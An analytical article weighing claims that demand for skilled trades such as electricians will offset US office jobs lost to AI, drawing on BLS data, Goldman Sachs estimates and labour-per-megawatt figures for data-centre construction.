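# Can Demand for Skilled Trades Offset Office Jobs Lost to AI?

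## The claim, the occupations and the statistics

The skilled trades are manual occupations that require long practical training, such as electrician, plumber, pipefitter, welder, and heating and cooling technician. In 2025 and 2026, several American executives, trade associations and officials argued that demand for these workers would make up for office jobs lost to artificial intelligence (AI). In this debate, office jobs are professional, managerial, administrative and sales jobs that mainly involve working with information.

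The argument rests on a building boom. AI runs in data centres, which are warehouse-size buildings full of servers, power gear and cooling equipment. They need a lot of wiring and pipework, and a stronger power grid. The United States is also trying to bring factories back from abroad. In its strongest form, the claim is that AI can draft a contract or reconcile an account but can't wire a switchboard, and that greater use of AI means more switchboards to wire. Employers already struggle to find electricians, and the jobs pay well and don't require a degree. On this view, AI creates trade jobs at about the same time as it removes office jobs.

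The *Fortune* reporter Fore (2026), in *Google data center lead says ‘hundreds of thousands’ of skilled trade jobs*, collected several executives' statements about the prospects for skilled trades. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, said in 2025 that "the skilled craft segment of every economy is going to see a boom". Mary Barra, chief executive of General Motors, called a trade career "maybe a little more AI-proof than some others" and put a technician's pay at $80,000 to $90,000. Tim Chadwick, who leads data centre operations for Google in Ohio and Indiana, wrote that "hundreds of thousands" of trade roles were open nationwide.

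Associated Builders and Contractors, a trade association, estimated that construction had to attract 349,000 net new workers in 2026, according to *A dire electrician shortage is a ‘life or death’ threat* (Fore, 2026). The same article reports that Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, named the shortage of electricians as the biggest problem slowing the company's data centre expansion in the United States. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects AI's electricity use to create work for electricians on the grid, according to its *Electricians* profile.

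Most of these speakers have an interest in the matter. Nvidia sells chips for data centres, Google and Microsoft build the centres, and contractors want trainees. That doesn't make them wrong, and companies are good sources on their own difficulty in finding electricians. But none of them compares the number of trade jobs gained with the number of office jobs lost.

Some of the doubt comes from inside the trades. Jason Dedon, business manager of a Baton Rouge local of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers, compared data centre work to eating an elephant. Fore quotes him as saying, "even the biggest elephant ends. Then what are you going to eat?"

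### Three claims in one

"Make up for" can mean that the economy gains as many trade jobs as it loses office jobs. An eighteen-month construction job isn't equal to a permanent one, so the fair unit for comparing them is the worker-year, which is one person working full time for a year.

"Offset" can also mean that the new jobs pay as well as the old ones. The median power-line worker earns about as much as two median office-support workers combined, so one new line job for every two lost clerical jobs would keep total pay level while employment fell. Conversely, replacing a software developer's job with an electrician's would keep employment level but cut the hourly wage by more than half.

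The claim can also mean that the people who lose office jobs get the trade jobs. This version is the most demanding, and it matters most to someone who has just been laid off. An electrician's apprenticeship takes four or five years, most states then require a licence, and the work may be several states away. Barra's remark was about what high school students should hear, and even if it is excellent advice for them, it may not help a fifty-year-old claims adjuster.

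### How many people, and what they earn

American statistics have no category called "skilled trades". The occupations that matter most here are those that data centres, power grids and factories all use. Electricians install and repair wiring and controls inside buildings, while line workers install and repair the lines that carry power to those buildings. Plumbers and pipefitters share a category, though pipefitters mostly work on industrial pipes and the heating and cooling systems of large buildings.

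The job counts below include the self-employed. The electrician figures are the newest. The others come from three entries in the previous year's edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' occupational handbook: *Plumbers, Pipefitters, and Steamfitters*, *Heating, Air Conditioning, and Refrigeration Mechanics and Installers* and *Electrical Power-Line Installers and Repairers*. Median pay, the wage that half the workers in an occupation exceed, is for May 2025. The median for plumbers comes from the Bureau's overview of the building trades.

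| Trade | Jobs | Median yearly pay | Projected new jobs over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricians | 821,000 (2025) | $63,190 | 75,900 |
| Plumbers and pipefitters | 504,500 (2024) | $63,800 | 22,700 |
| Heating and cooling technicians | 425,200 (2024) | $61,010 | 34,500 |
| Power-line workers | 127,400 (2024) | $95,320 | 8,400 |

That makes about 1.9 million jobs. Welders hold several hundred thousand more, many of them in factories, and their median pay was lower, at $51,000 in May 2024. Surveys of employers give somewhat different totals because they leave out the self-employed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) lists 757,220 electricians in May 2025. For the same month, Wagedex's *Electrical Power-Line Installers and Repairers Salary*, a copy of the government data, lists 131,070 line workers, and Wagedex lists 409,670 heating and cooling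 technicians.

Office occupations employ far more people than the skilled trades. The figures again come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics survey of May 2025 and count only employees. Yearly pay is the median hourly wage multiplied by the survey's standard 2,080 hours.

| Office group | Employees | Median yearly pay |
|---|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 17.8 million | about $47,400 |
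| Management | 11.1 million | about $126,500 |
| Business and financial operations | 10.5 million | about $82,700 |
| Sales, without retail sales workers | 5.7 million | about $68,000 to $76,000 for most sales representatives |
| Computer and mathematical | 5.3 million | about $109,300 |
| Architecture and engineering | 2.6 million | about $99,500 |
| Legal | 1.3 million | about $102,500 |

Together these groups have about 54 million employees, more than a third of all the jobs in the survey. The grouping is rough, since it includes food service managers, who don't spend their days at a desk, and leaves out scientists and journalists, but no reasonable change to it would alter the proportions much. There are nearly thirty office workers for every worker in the four trades. There are more than eight for every worker in construction and extraction as a whole, which employs 6.4 million people,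 including labourers and carpenters. If AI removed 1% of office jobs, about 540,000 would be lost, equal to more than a quarter of the current workforce in the four trades.

Huang also said the numbers would be "doubling and doubling and doubling every single year". Three doublings would turn 821,000 electricians into 6.6 million, more than the whole construction and extraction workforce, so the remark is best read as enthusiasm.

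The pay figures support the claim better than the job counts do. The median electrician earns a third more than the median office-support worker, and office support is the largest group in the table. But the median electrician earns about a quarter less than business and financial staff and about 40 percent less than computer staff. Whether trade jobs can match the pay of lost office jobs therefore depends heavily on which office workers AI displaces. Barra's $80,000 to $90,000 is above the median for electricians, even in manufacturing ($74,550), but better-paid electricians do earn that much, and the top tenth earn more than $108,510. The official figures also exclude overtime, which is common on construction sites, so they understate what many tradespeople earn.

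### What each statistic measures

Monthly US employment news comes from two surveys, both described in the government release reprinted in the Jefferson County Post's *Payroll employment increases by 139,000 in May; unemployment rate unchanged at 4.2%*. The payroll survey asks employers how many people they pay, and provides figures on jobs, hours and earnings by industry. The household survey asks people whether they are working or looking for work, and provides the unemployment rate, broken down by age, sex and race.

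A third survey measures job openings, the posts employers are trying to fill at the end of each month. Unlike the surveys, the Bureau's projections are a scenario for how many jobs each industry and occupation would have in ten years under stated assumptions.

Much confusion comes from treating industries as occupations. The payroll survey's count for electrical contractors includes their bookkeepers but excludes electricians employed by hospitals. About 66 percent of electricians work for electrical and wiring contractors, 7 percent are self-employed, 6 percent work in manufacturing, and the rest work in other industries. The job-openings survey likewise publishes a figure for construction but none for electricians. Chadwick's claim of hundreds of thousands of open trade roles therefore can't be checked against an official count.

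The yearly survey behind the pay figures does count jobs by occupation, but a sudden change in the occupations employers hire for takes time to appear. This is because its May 2025 estimates draw on six rounds of responses going back to November 2022.

### Openings are not empty posts

The most misused number in the debate is the projection for electricians. Articles published before late August 2026 use the 2024 to 2034 edition. Trade Colleges' *Electrician Career Guide 2026* (2026) gives that edition's main figures as 9 percent growth on 818,700 jobs and roughly 81,000 openings a year. These openings are easy to misread as jobs that nobody is there to take. Workyard, which sells software to contractors, wrote that the Bureau's outlook for electricians included "more jobs than can be filled".

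The projection doesn't contain any such finding. The Bureau defines an opening as a hire that employers will need to make, either because the occupation is growing or because somebody has left it. An electrician who retires or becomes a building inspector creates an opening, so even a shrinking occupation has openings every year.

In the newer edition, for 2025 to 2035, the Bureau of Labor Statistics again expects 9 percent growth, from 821,000 electricians to 896,900, with about 72,700 openings a year. Growth accounts for about 7,600 of those openings, or roughly one in ten, and the rest replace people who leave. Expected openings are about 8,300 a year lower than in the previous edition, but expected growth hardly changed, so nearly all of the drop must come from fewer expected departures. The openings figure can therefore change even when demand for electricians does not.

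Other forecasts have the same ambiguity. Fore reports that the country needs more than 300,000 new electricians over the next decade to meet demand from AI, and that about 200,000 will retire. If the 300,000 are all additional jobs, the forecast is about four times the Bureau's. If they include replacements for the retirees, it implies growth of about 100,000, not far above the Bureau's 75,900.

The projections also could not show a general labour shortage if one were coming. The technical note to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) explains that the method assumes full employment in the final year and ties the number of jobs to the number of workers. It therefore assumes that by 2035 a clerk whose job disappears has found other work, or that someone else has filled the gap in employment.

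The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects office and administrative support to lose 752,100 jobs over the decade, partly because of AI. The four trades in the table gain about 141,500 between them, a total that combines figures from the two editions. The bureau expects the whole construction industry to gain 410,700 jobs, which is less than 1 percent of today's office jobs. Private health care and social assistance gains 2.2 million, so in the official scenario nurses and care workers offset much more of the office job loss than electricians do.

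In the same scenario, most other office work grows, with management up 6.2 percent, business and financial occupations up 5.5 percent and computer occupations up 7.3 percent. This is because the Bureau assumes that technology will advance at about its historical pace, and adjusts for AI only where it has convincing evidence of a lasting change. The Bureau warns in its technical note that if progress is much faster, its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results". Combining the electrician growth in these projections with office losses from a forecast of rapid automation therefore mixes two different assumptions about the pace of technology. Rapid automation would also change the outlook for electricians, by affecting how much gets built and how many people want the work.

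## Office jobs lost to AI and construction jobs gained so far

The investment bank Goldman Sachs has made the most direct attempt to measure the offset. Its economists estimate how many American jobs AI removes each month and, separately, how many construction jobs data centres have added. In 2026 the two estimates were fairly close and soon appeared together in headlines. But the economists used different methods for each, so subtracting one from the other requires some care.

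### The April estimate

In April 2026 the Goldman economist Elsie Peng estimated that AI had reduced US job growth by about 16,000 jobs a month over the previous year. According to *AI is cutting 16,000 U.S. jobs a month* (Lichtenberg, 2026) in *Fortune*, substitution, where AI does a worker's tasks, removed about 25,000 jobs a month, while augmentation, where AI makes workers more productive, added about 9,000.

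These job figures are estimates. According to Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost* (2026), Peng combined a score for how easily AI could displace each occupation with an index, built by International Monetary Fund economists, of how far AI can assist people in that occupation without replacing them. Customer service representatives and interior designers are both exposed to AI, for example, but designers score higher on the index because their tasks are less structured and they must visit sites. Insurance claims clerks and bill collectors are among the workers most at risk of being replaced, while judges and construction managers are among those AI is most likely to help.

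Peng then inferred the job effects by regression, a statistical method for estimating how one quantity varies with others. Any such estimate will wrongly attribute job losses to AI if something else reduced employment among claims clerks more than among judges in the same year and the analysis doesn't account for it.

Making workers more productive can add jobs if lower prices raise demand enough. Suppose AI lets an interior designer finish 20 percent more projects a year, and fees fall as a result. If customers then order 30 percent more projects, firms need about 8 percent more designers. If customers order only 10 percent more, firms need about 8 percent fewer. Peng's figure of plus 9,000 means that, on balance, the first case was more common in occupations with high augmentation scores.

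At 25,000 a month, substitution would remove 300,000 jobs in a year, a little over half a percent of the roughly 54 million office jobs in the United States. Peng thought the overall effect was probably smaller than the estimates because they don't fully capture hiring to build data centres or the extra demand for labour when AI raises productivity and incomes.

### What the 11,000 covers

Goldman's AI Adoption Tracker, a recurring report by the economists Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs, gave a lower estimate at the end of May, a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month, according to *Gen Z is losing the most in the AI economy* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The tracker also attributed 212,000 jobs added since 2022, and about 9,000 more each month, to data centre construction. These jobs were at electrical contractors, heating and cooling firms, and builders of utilities and commercial premises.

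Dong and Briggs's 9,000 jobs are in construction, while Peng's 9,000 are in occupations that AI assists, such as law and medicine. The two figures match by coincidence, but this makes it easy to count the same 9,000 twice or to assume that the April estimate already included the construction jobs.

*Fortune*'s coverage is inconsistent about whether the 11,000 figure includes construction. In June, Lichtenberg attributed the improvement from 16,000 to construction hiring, which implies that the 11,000 is net of new construction jobs. But the caption in the same article described the 11,000 as jobs lost "in AI-affected industries", and Lichtenberg used that description again in December. Those industries are mainly marketing, graphic design, customer service and software, and don't include construction. The figures don't support the first reading either, since subtracting the 9,000 construction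 jobs from 16,000 leaves 7,000.

Briggs's comments in the summer also suggest that the 11,000 figure excludes construction. Briggs said on a Goldman podcast that AI was reducing payroll growth by 10,000 to 15,000 jobs a month, mostly in technology, management consulting and graphic design, as the Miami Herald's *Goldman Sachs sends strong wake-up call to Americans on AI job impact* reported. The 11,000 is within that range, so it is probably the loss in exposed industries before counting any jobs gained from data centres, though this can't be confirmed without a published breakdown.

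On that reading, construction made up for about four-fifths of the loss in the spring of 2026, leaving a gap of some 2,000 jobs a month. If the 11,000 figure already includes construction gains, the loss without them was about 20,000 jobs a month, and construction made up for less than half of it.

### Construction jobs above trend

The newest edition of the tracker, published on December 1, seems to put construction ahead. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that Dong and Briggs counted 319,000 construction jobs from data centres since 2022, against 208,000 layoffs that companies had attributed to AI since May 2023. Goldman's figures over the year follow, with the March figure taken from Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the US Labor Market?* (2026).

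| Reported in 2026 | AI's net monthly effect on jobs | Construction jobs linked to data centres since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| March | | 216,000 |
| April | −16,000 | |
| June | −11,000 | 212,000 |
| July | −10,000 to −15,000 | |
| December | | 319,000 |

Goldman estimates the construction jobs gained by measuring how far employment at the kinds of firm that data centres use has risen above the trend for construction as a whole. This is a sensible way to isolate the boom, but the figure is less reliable than it looks because it isn't a count of people working on data centres and can change without anyone being hired for one. If housebuilders lay people off, the general trend weakens, and employment at electrical contractors is further above it. If a worker leaves a housebuilder to join an electrical contractor, the measured gain rises while total construction employment stays the same.

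Hiring alone can hardly explain the changes in the estimate. It fell by 4,000 between March and June, when data centres were supposedly adding 9,000 jobs a month, then rose by 107,000 in six months, or nearly 18,000 a month. Official payroll figures show slower growth. Nonresidential specialty trade contractors, which do wiring, plumbing and similar work in commercial and industrial buildings, added an average of 6,000 jobs a month in the year before August 2026, according to Fox Business' *Job growth rebounded in August with solid gains*. They added 8,800 in November. Goldman counts a wider group of firms, so the figures needn't match. Still, part of the jump to 319,000 probably reflects weakness elsewhere in construction. All of construction gained only about 8,000 jobs in November, so the rest of the industry shrank slightly.

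The layoff count is weaker still. It includes only cuts that a company announced and blamed on AI, and leaves out posts that employers didn't refill. It may also include cuts that had little to do with AI doing anyone's work. Andy Challenger, whose firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks layoff announcements, said in April that the money for these posts was going to AI even where AI wasn't taking over the work. Some companies may therefore be cutting staff to pay for hardware. At those companies, the same budget decision eliminates office jobs and creates construction jobs, whether or not the software works.

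These announcements also vary widely from month to month. By Challenger's count, employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 cuts in May but only 1,265 in October. AI did not become much worse at office work between those months, so the count depends more on what companies chose to announce, and when, than on how much work AI was doing. Subtracting 208,000 from 319,000 therefore doesn't show that AI has created 111,000 more jobs than it has destroyed.

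### Young workers in exposed jobs

Payroll records can be used to check Goldman's modelling, and they include job losses that layoff announcements miss. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used data from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with over 26 million American workers. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. They sorted occupations into five equal groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or take over, and compared employment before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

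For workers of all ages taken together, employment growth differed little by exposure to AI. Employment grew by about 4 percent to June 2026 in the most exposed fifth of occupations, against about 6 percent for the whole sample. Among workers aged 22 to 25, it fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. The widely quoted 19 percent gap compares these two results. If employment in both groups started at 100, it would be 89 in the more exposed group, which is 19 percent below the 110 in the other. Lost jobs account for more than half of the gap, but nearly half reflects growth in the less exposed occupations. By the same measure, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025.

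This gap arose mainly because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more of them. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use AI to assist with their work.

How much of this is due to AI is still disputed. According to Fortune (2026), economists at Google blamed interest rates and other critics blamed overhiring by technology firms. Neither explanation is enough alone, because the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked and remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms and computer occupations. It is harder to dismiss the objections that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and that national surveys show a smaller gap than the ADP sample, which leans towards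 large firms and exposed occupations. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the same work, Brynjolfsson and colleagues call the results descriptive and say they can't yet tell how much of the gap AI caused.

Research on the whole labour market has mostly found small effects or none. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite three 2025 studies (Chandar; Eckhardt and Goldschlag; Gimbel and colleagues) that found no widespread decline in jobs exposed to AI. Fortune (2025) reported that Goldman's analysts still saw no relationship between AI exposure and labour market outcomes across the economy in December 2025. They did find that companies that discussed AI in connection with their workforce had cut job openings more sharply.

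By August 2026, Goldman Sachs had found that AI had a small effect on headcount growth. Across occupations in the United States, Canada and France, 10 percent exposure to AI was associated with growth that was 0.1 percentage points a year slower. For Americans early in their careers, the effect was more than 0.2 points, according to *Goldman Sachs*, an article about the study in the Romanian newspaper Bursa. Some industries had nevertheless lost a large part of their workforce. Employment in US call centres was 39 percent below its historical trend, according to a summary by the staffing firm Kelly Education.

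These results are compatible because call centres and junior office posts make up a small share of all jobs, so a steep fall there barely moves the national average. Employers have so far adjusted mostly by advertising fewer jobs. This matters more for the offset, because the people affected are often in their early twenties and have no office career to give up, which makes a move into the trades easier.

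Workers who lose an AI-exposed job have a harder time finding work than other laid-off workers. The Goldman economist Pierfrancesco Mei found that those displaced since 2025 took about a month longer to find work and were roughly 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*). Workers aged 35 and over took about five weeks longer than other displaced workers to return to full-time work, and younger workers took about three weeks longer. These delays would probably be smaller if construction were readily absorbing these workers.

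### The national jobs figures

These changes are hard to see in the national statistics. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. Yet unemployment fell from 4.1 to 4.0 percent because the labour force, which is everyone working or looking for work, shrank by about 178,000 in the month. It shrank by a million over the year.

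Economists disagreed about what this meant. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called the report "awesomely strong", saying that nearly everyone who wanted a job had one. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union called it "shockingly weak" and noted that pay was rising more slowly than prices. Hourly wages had grown by 3 percent over the year and prices by 3.7 percent.

AI doesn't obviously explain the November fall in jobs. Leisure and hospitality lost 31,000 jobs, transport and warehousing 13,000 and government 12,000, and most of those are not the jobs that language models threaten first. Construction gained 8,000 jobs and manufacturing 13,000, and Rainey credits AI investment with helping manufacturing. The clearest sign of trouble in office work is in the information industry, which includes publishing, broadcasting and data processing. It lost an average of 8,000 jobs a month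 over the year to August, and 23,000 in August itself. But that industry has problems besides AI, and most office workers work in other industries.

An effect of 11,000 jobs a month is also too small to confirm or rule out with these figures. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first reported a gain of 165,000 jobs for October in *The Employment Situation* (2026). A month later it lowered its figures for September and October by a combined 78,000 jobs. That correction averages 39,000 jobs a month, more than three times Goldman's estimate of AI's monthly effect.

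Low unemployment doesn't show that the offset is working, because unemployment can stay low without job growth when the labour force is shrinking. Layoffs are also rare for now. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* that employers made 5.4 million hires in September and laid off 1.6 million people, or 1 percent of payrolls. Office jobs lost to AI and construction jobs gained from it are both hard to detect among so many hires and layoffs.

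### From thousands a month to millions

Goldman expects far larger displacement later, and it raised its forecast during 2026. In August 2025 Briggs and Dong estimated that widespread adoption of AI would displace 6 to 7 percent of American workers, or 3 to 14 percent depending on the assumptions. Briggs still used 6 to 7 percent in March 2026, over a transition of about ten years. In June Goldman raised the estimate to about 9 percent, or 15 million people. In October Briggs forecast that up to 9 percent would be displaced and that slower hiring would reduce employment by another 3 percent (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*).

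The increase comes from a change in method, since both the old and new estimates assume that AI eventually raises productivity by 15 percent. Briggs now starts from the historical pattern that each 1 percent gain in productivity from technology raises the rate of job destruction by about half a percentage point over two years. Multiplying 15 by one half gives 7.5 percent, so the published 9 percent implies a factor nearer 0.6. A small change in that factor changes the estimate by millions of people, and the factor is based on earlier technologies that did quite different things from AI.

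The trades would not have to absorb all 15 million displaced workers, because the new jobs could be in any occupation. The American economy already creates about 30 million jobs a year and destroys about 29 million. Briggs calculates that a 5 percent increase in job creation would be enough to absorb everyone AI displaces. That is 1.5 million extra jobs a year, or 15 million over a decade. In July, Briggs expected the rise in unemployment to stay below one percentage point in any year if the transition took ten years.

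Data centre construction could supply only a small part of those 125,000 extra jobs a month. The 9,000 construction jobs a month are 7 percent of that total, and even the 18,000 implied by Goldman's latest figures would be about 14 percent. The 15 million is about eight times the number of people now working in the four main trades, so if even a small share of them looked for trade work, they could affect pay in those trades.

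Displacement is also unlikely to arrive evenly. Briggs found that companies tend to automate when business is bad. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, held steady while the economy grew, then dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 and never recovered. Across 25 occupations that earlier technologies disrupted, employment fell by an extra 4 percent over five years for each percentage point that national unemployment rose. In its outlook for 2027, Goldman doesn't forecast a recession and expects the larger effects in later years. The near balance between office losses and construction gains in 2026 was therefore measured in conditions where automation has usually done the least damage, so it can't be projected to a downturn.

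There are good reasons to doubt the forecast. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that as AI takes over the core of a job, the surrounding work of checking and supervising grows. On the podcast with Briggs, the MIT economist Neil Thompson said he expected companies to adopt AI more slowly than in the models, partly because regulated industries need data access and official approvals. But in Census Bureau figures that Goldman compiled, the share of US workplaces using AI rose from 19.5 percent in the spring tracker to 25 percent in December's, 2.3 points above what firms themselves had predicted six months earlier.

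The construction gains, unlike the office losses, also depend on continued growth. If companies build the same amount of data centre space every year, they keep existing crews busy but need few additional workers. To keep adding 9,000 jobs a month, they must build more each year. Goldman thought in October that AI investment's boost to economic growth could peak by early 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Warns AI Is Cutting Jobs Beyond Silicon Valley* (2026). After such a peak, the monthly gain in construction jobs could shrink to nothing even if spending stayed very high.

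If AI removed 11,000 office jobs a month for two years while construction added 9,000 a month, 264,000 office jobs would be lost and 216,000 construction jobs gained, a shortfall of 48,000. If building then levelled off and added no more jobs while office losses continued at the same pace, the shortfall would grow to 180,000 within a year. If building stopped, the 216,000 construction jobs would be lost too.

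## How much labour a data centre takes to build and run

Goldman infers from employment figures how many jobs data centres account for. Another approach is to add up the hours of work a data centre needs. These estimates usually give labour per megawatt (MW), because engineers size data centres by the power they draw. A gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 MW, enough to supply about 400,000 Virginia homes, based on figures from JLARC, the audit body of Virginia's legislature.

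### From bare ground to running servers

JLARC found in 2024 that a single building usually takes 12 to 18 months to build, and a whole campus can take five years or more. Surveyors and heavy-equipment operators first clear and level the land and dig trenches for power feeds, fibre-optic cable and water pipes. Labourers then pour the foundations, and crane operators and steelworkers put up the shell. To save time, builders often use precast concrete panels, according to OpenSpace, a construction software firm.

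The crew is largest when the power and cooling systems go in. Electricians install transformers, which lower the incoming voltage, and switchgear, which routes power and cuts it off when something fails. They also connect backup generators and run miles of cable to the servers. Pipefitters and cooling technicians weld chilled-water pipes and install the machines that remove heat. These trades work close together, and each layer of pipe and cable hides the last, so mistakes are expensive to find later.

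The last stage before opening is commissioning, when crews test each system alone and then all of them together. Electricians, for example, check newly connected transformers for hot spots. Classet, a staffing software company, looked for a major builder's published headcount for each stage and found none, so estimates of how the number of workers changes from stage to stage come mostly from people in the business.

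Electrical work is the largest part of the job because nearly everything in the building either carries power or removes the heat it produces, and operators want spare equipment in case any of it fails. A cabinet of AI servers draws 40 to 50 kilowatts, compared with 5 to 10 in older data centres, according to *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Air can't carry away that much heat from one cabinet, so pipefitters have to bring liquid to the servers.

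### Five worker-years per megawatt

CSIS assumes that each megawatt of data centre takes about 5 worker-years to build. It adds 6 worker-years for each megawatt of new power generation and 0.05 for transmission lines. Electricians supply about 1,800 hours, or 0.9 of a worker-year, of the 5 worker-years. CSIS estimates that an ordinary office building takes 200 to 400 hours of electricians' work per megawatt.

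The table applies these rates to a single 300 MW site and to the 50 GW that CSIS expects by 2030 if AI spending stays high. It assumes that every megawatt of data centre needs a new megawatt of generation.

| Worker-years | Per megawatt | 300 MW site | 50 GW by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre | 5 | 1,500 | 250,000 |
| *Electricians' part of that* | *0.9* | *270* | *45,000* |
| Power generation | 6 | 1,800 | 300,000 |
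| Transmission | 0.05 | 15 | 2,500 |
| Total | 11.05 | 3,315 | 552,500 |

Electricians work 540,000 hours at the 300 MW site, or 270 worker-years. If the job lasts 18 months, the site employs an average of 1,000 people, including 180 electricians. The crew is larger at the peak and smaller at the start and end of the job.

Spread over five years, the work for the 50 GW comes to about 110,500 full-time jobs. Only 50,000 of them are at data centres, and most of the rest are at power plants. The data centres would employ 9,000 electricians a year, about 1 percent of the country's electricians.

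CSIS's headline estimate is higher, at roughly 140,000 more skilled workers needed in the United States by 2030. Timing probably explains the difference. Fitting the same 552,500 worker-years into four years instead of five gives 138,000 jobs. A five-year programme that speeds up would also reach 140,000 in its last year, when companies would be building nearly 13 GW a year instead of the average 10. On either reading, 140,000 is the size of the workforce at a busy time, so adding it up for each year would count the same workers repeatedly.

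The word "skilled" also overstates the training that some of these jobs require. The total covers electricians, pipefitters, welders, equipment operators and construction labourers, according to Smith's *Can the United States Meet Skilled Trade Labor Demand Through 2030?*, a summary of the study. Labourers seldom need long training.

The figure of 140,000 workers comes from the highest of three scenarios, in which AI changes the economy as much as electricity did and investment continues past 2030. In the middle scenario, modelled on the personal computer, the surge lasts until 2028 and requires just over 100,000 workers. The lowest is modelled on the dot-com boom, with investment peaking in 2025, and requires 63,000. Companies were still expanding their plans in 2026, so investment does not seem to have peaked when the lowest scenario assumes, but a bust could still follow.

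All three depend on how much power AI will need. CSIS first projected 80 GW for the highest scenario, then cut this to 50 GW after concluding that AI chips run at about 60 percent of capacity, not 90. At lower utilisation, companies must buy more chips to do the same work, and this added cost slows growth in the model because their budgets drive it. At 80 GW, the labour requirement would have been 60 percent higher.

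Even the high scenario's 140,000 jobs equal only about a quarter of 1 percent of American office jobs, or about thirteen months of losses at Goldman's rate of 11,000 a month.

### Checking the rate against real sites

CSIS chose its three overall rates itself and used public data only for the split between occupations. For data centres, it started with the staffing of firms that build nonresidential buildings. These firms are mostly general contractors, which hire other firms to do the wiring, so their payrolls are a poor guide to how many electricians a data centre needs.

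A better check is Abilene, Texas, the first campus of Stargate, the programme of data centres that Oracle and others are building for OpenAI. Its crews had worked nearly 20 million hours by June 2026, according to *Facts About Construction Safety in Abilene* (Souders, 2026), a post by an Oracle executive answering criticism of the site's safety record. That is about 10,000 worker-years, or more than 8 for each megawatt of the campus's planned 1.2 GW capacity (w.media, *Crusoe tops off final AI data center in Abilene, Texas*). This rate is two-thirds higher than CSIS's, though some of the hours may have gone into the gas turbines on the site.

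CSIS's estimate of electricians' hours looks further off. In Louisiana, where Meta is building a campus, the local union was wondering how to find 1,000 or 2,000 electricians for a project with 5,000 construction jobs, according to *The DATA CENTER Surge*, an article from the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW). That would make electricians 20 to 40 percent of the crew, while CSIS's figures imply 18 percent. If electricians worked the same 20 to 40 percent of the hours at Abilene, they would put in between 3,300 and 6,700 hours per megawatt, roughly two to four times CSIS's 1,800.

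An older estimate also suggests that CSIS's rate of 1,800 hours per megawatt is too low. Kenny Mullins, who ran the union's Atlanta local, estimated that its members had worked about 25 million hours on data centres in five years, according to IBEW's *A 21st Century Goldrush Inside the Race to Store the World’s Data*. At CSIS's rate, they would have wired nearly 14 GW, but all the data centres in Virginia, the world's largest market, used only about 5 GW in 2024. Mullins's estimate is rough and includes refitting older buildings, but no plausible correction would reduce it enough to match CSIS's rate.

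The union's better-known claim is that 45 to 70 percent of the cost of building a data centre goes to the electrical subcontractor, a range Fortune repeated in March 2026. The estimate predates the AI boom and came from two executives in the *Goldrush* article. One ran the electrical contractor Dynalectric in Washington, and the other was president of Sabey Data Centers, which one of the union's pension plans partly owns. Neither was a disinterested source, but the low end of their range has some support from Giga Energy, a supplier to the industry, which puts electrical systems at 40 to 45 percent of construction cost.

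Much of the electrical subcontractor's share buys transformers, switchgear and other equipment, so electricians don't necessarily do half the work. "Construction cost" also leaves out the servers. JLARC found that construction made up about 20 percent of what companies invested in Virginia's data centres. If the union's range applies to that part, the electrical subcontractor receives roughly 9 to 14 percent of the whole investment.

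The cost claim still provides a check on the labour estimate. Giga Energy puts construction costs at $8 million to $12 million per megawatt. At $10 million, the electrical subcontractor would receive $4.5 million to $7 million per megawatt. A fully trained electrician in Virginia earns about $56 an hour. If benefits and overheads double that, CSIS's 1,800 hours cost about $200,000, or less than 5 percent of the smaller contract. That share seems implausibly low for a firm whose business is installation. If labour made up a fifth of the smaller contract, that money would cover about 8,000 hours.

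These checks are imprecise, but they all suggest that CSIS's rates are too low, especially for electricians. At Abilene's overall rate, building 50 GW of data centres and the power plants to run them would employ about 144,000 people a year for five years instead of 110,500. At 5,000 electrician-hours per megawatt, the data centres would occupy 25,000 electricians a year, or 3 percent of the trade. That is a small share nationally, but it is enough to cause shortages where building is concentrated. Meta's Louisiana site, for example, could need several times the 500 members of the nearest union local.

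The rate may also fall. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that models data centre construction, expects modular building, in which factories assemble large sections in advance, to reduce the work on site. Some of that work moves off site rather than disappearing. One contractor opened a workshop in Maryland to prefabricate parts for Virginia data centres, and it employs 120 union electrical workers.

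### OpenAI's fifth of the workforce

OpenAI has published a much larger estimate, based on an analysis it commissioned. In an October letter to the White House science office, Lehane (2025), the company's chief global affairs officer, wrote that OpenAI's plans for the next five years would require about a fifth of the people now working "in skilled trades such as specialized electricians and mechanics". The letter doesn't give a headcount or a list of trades.

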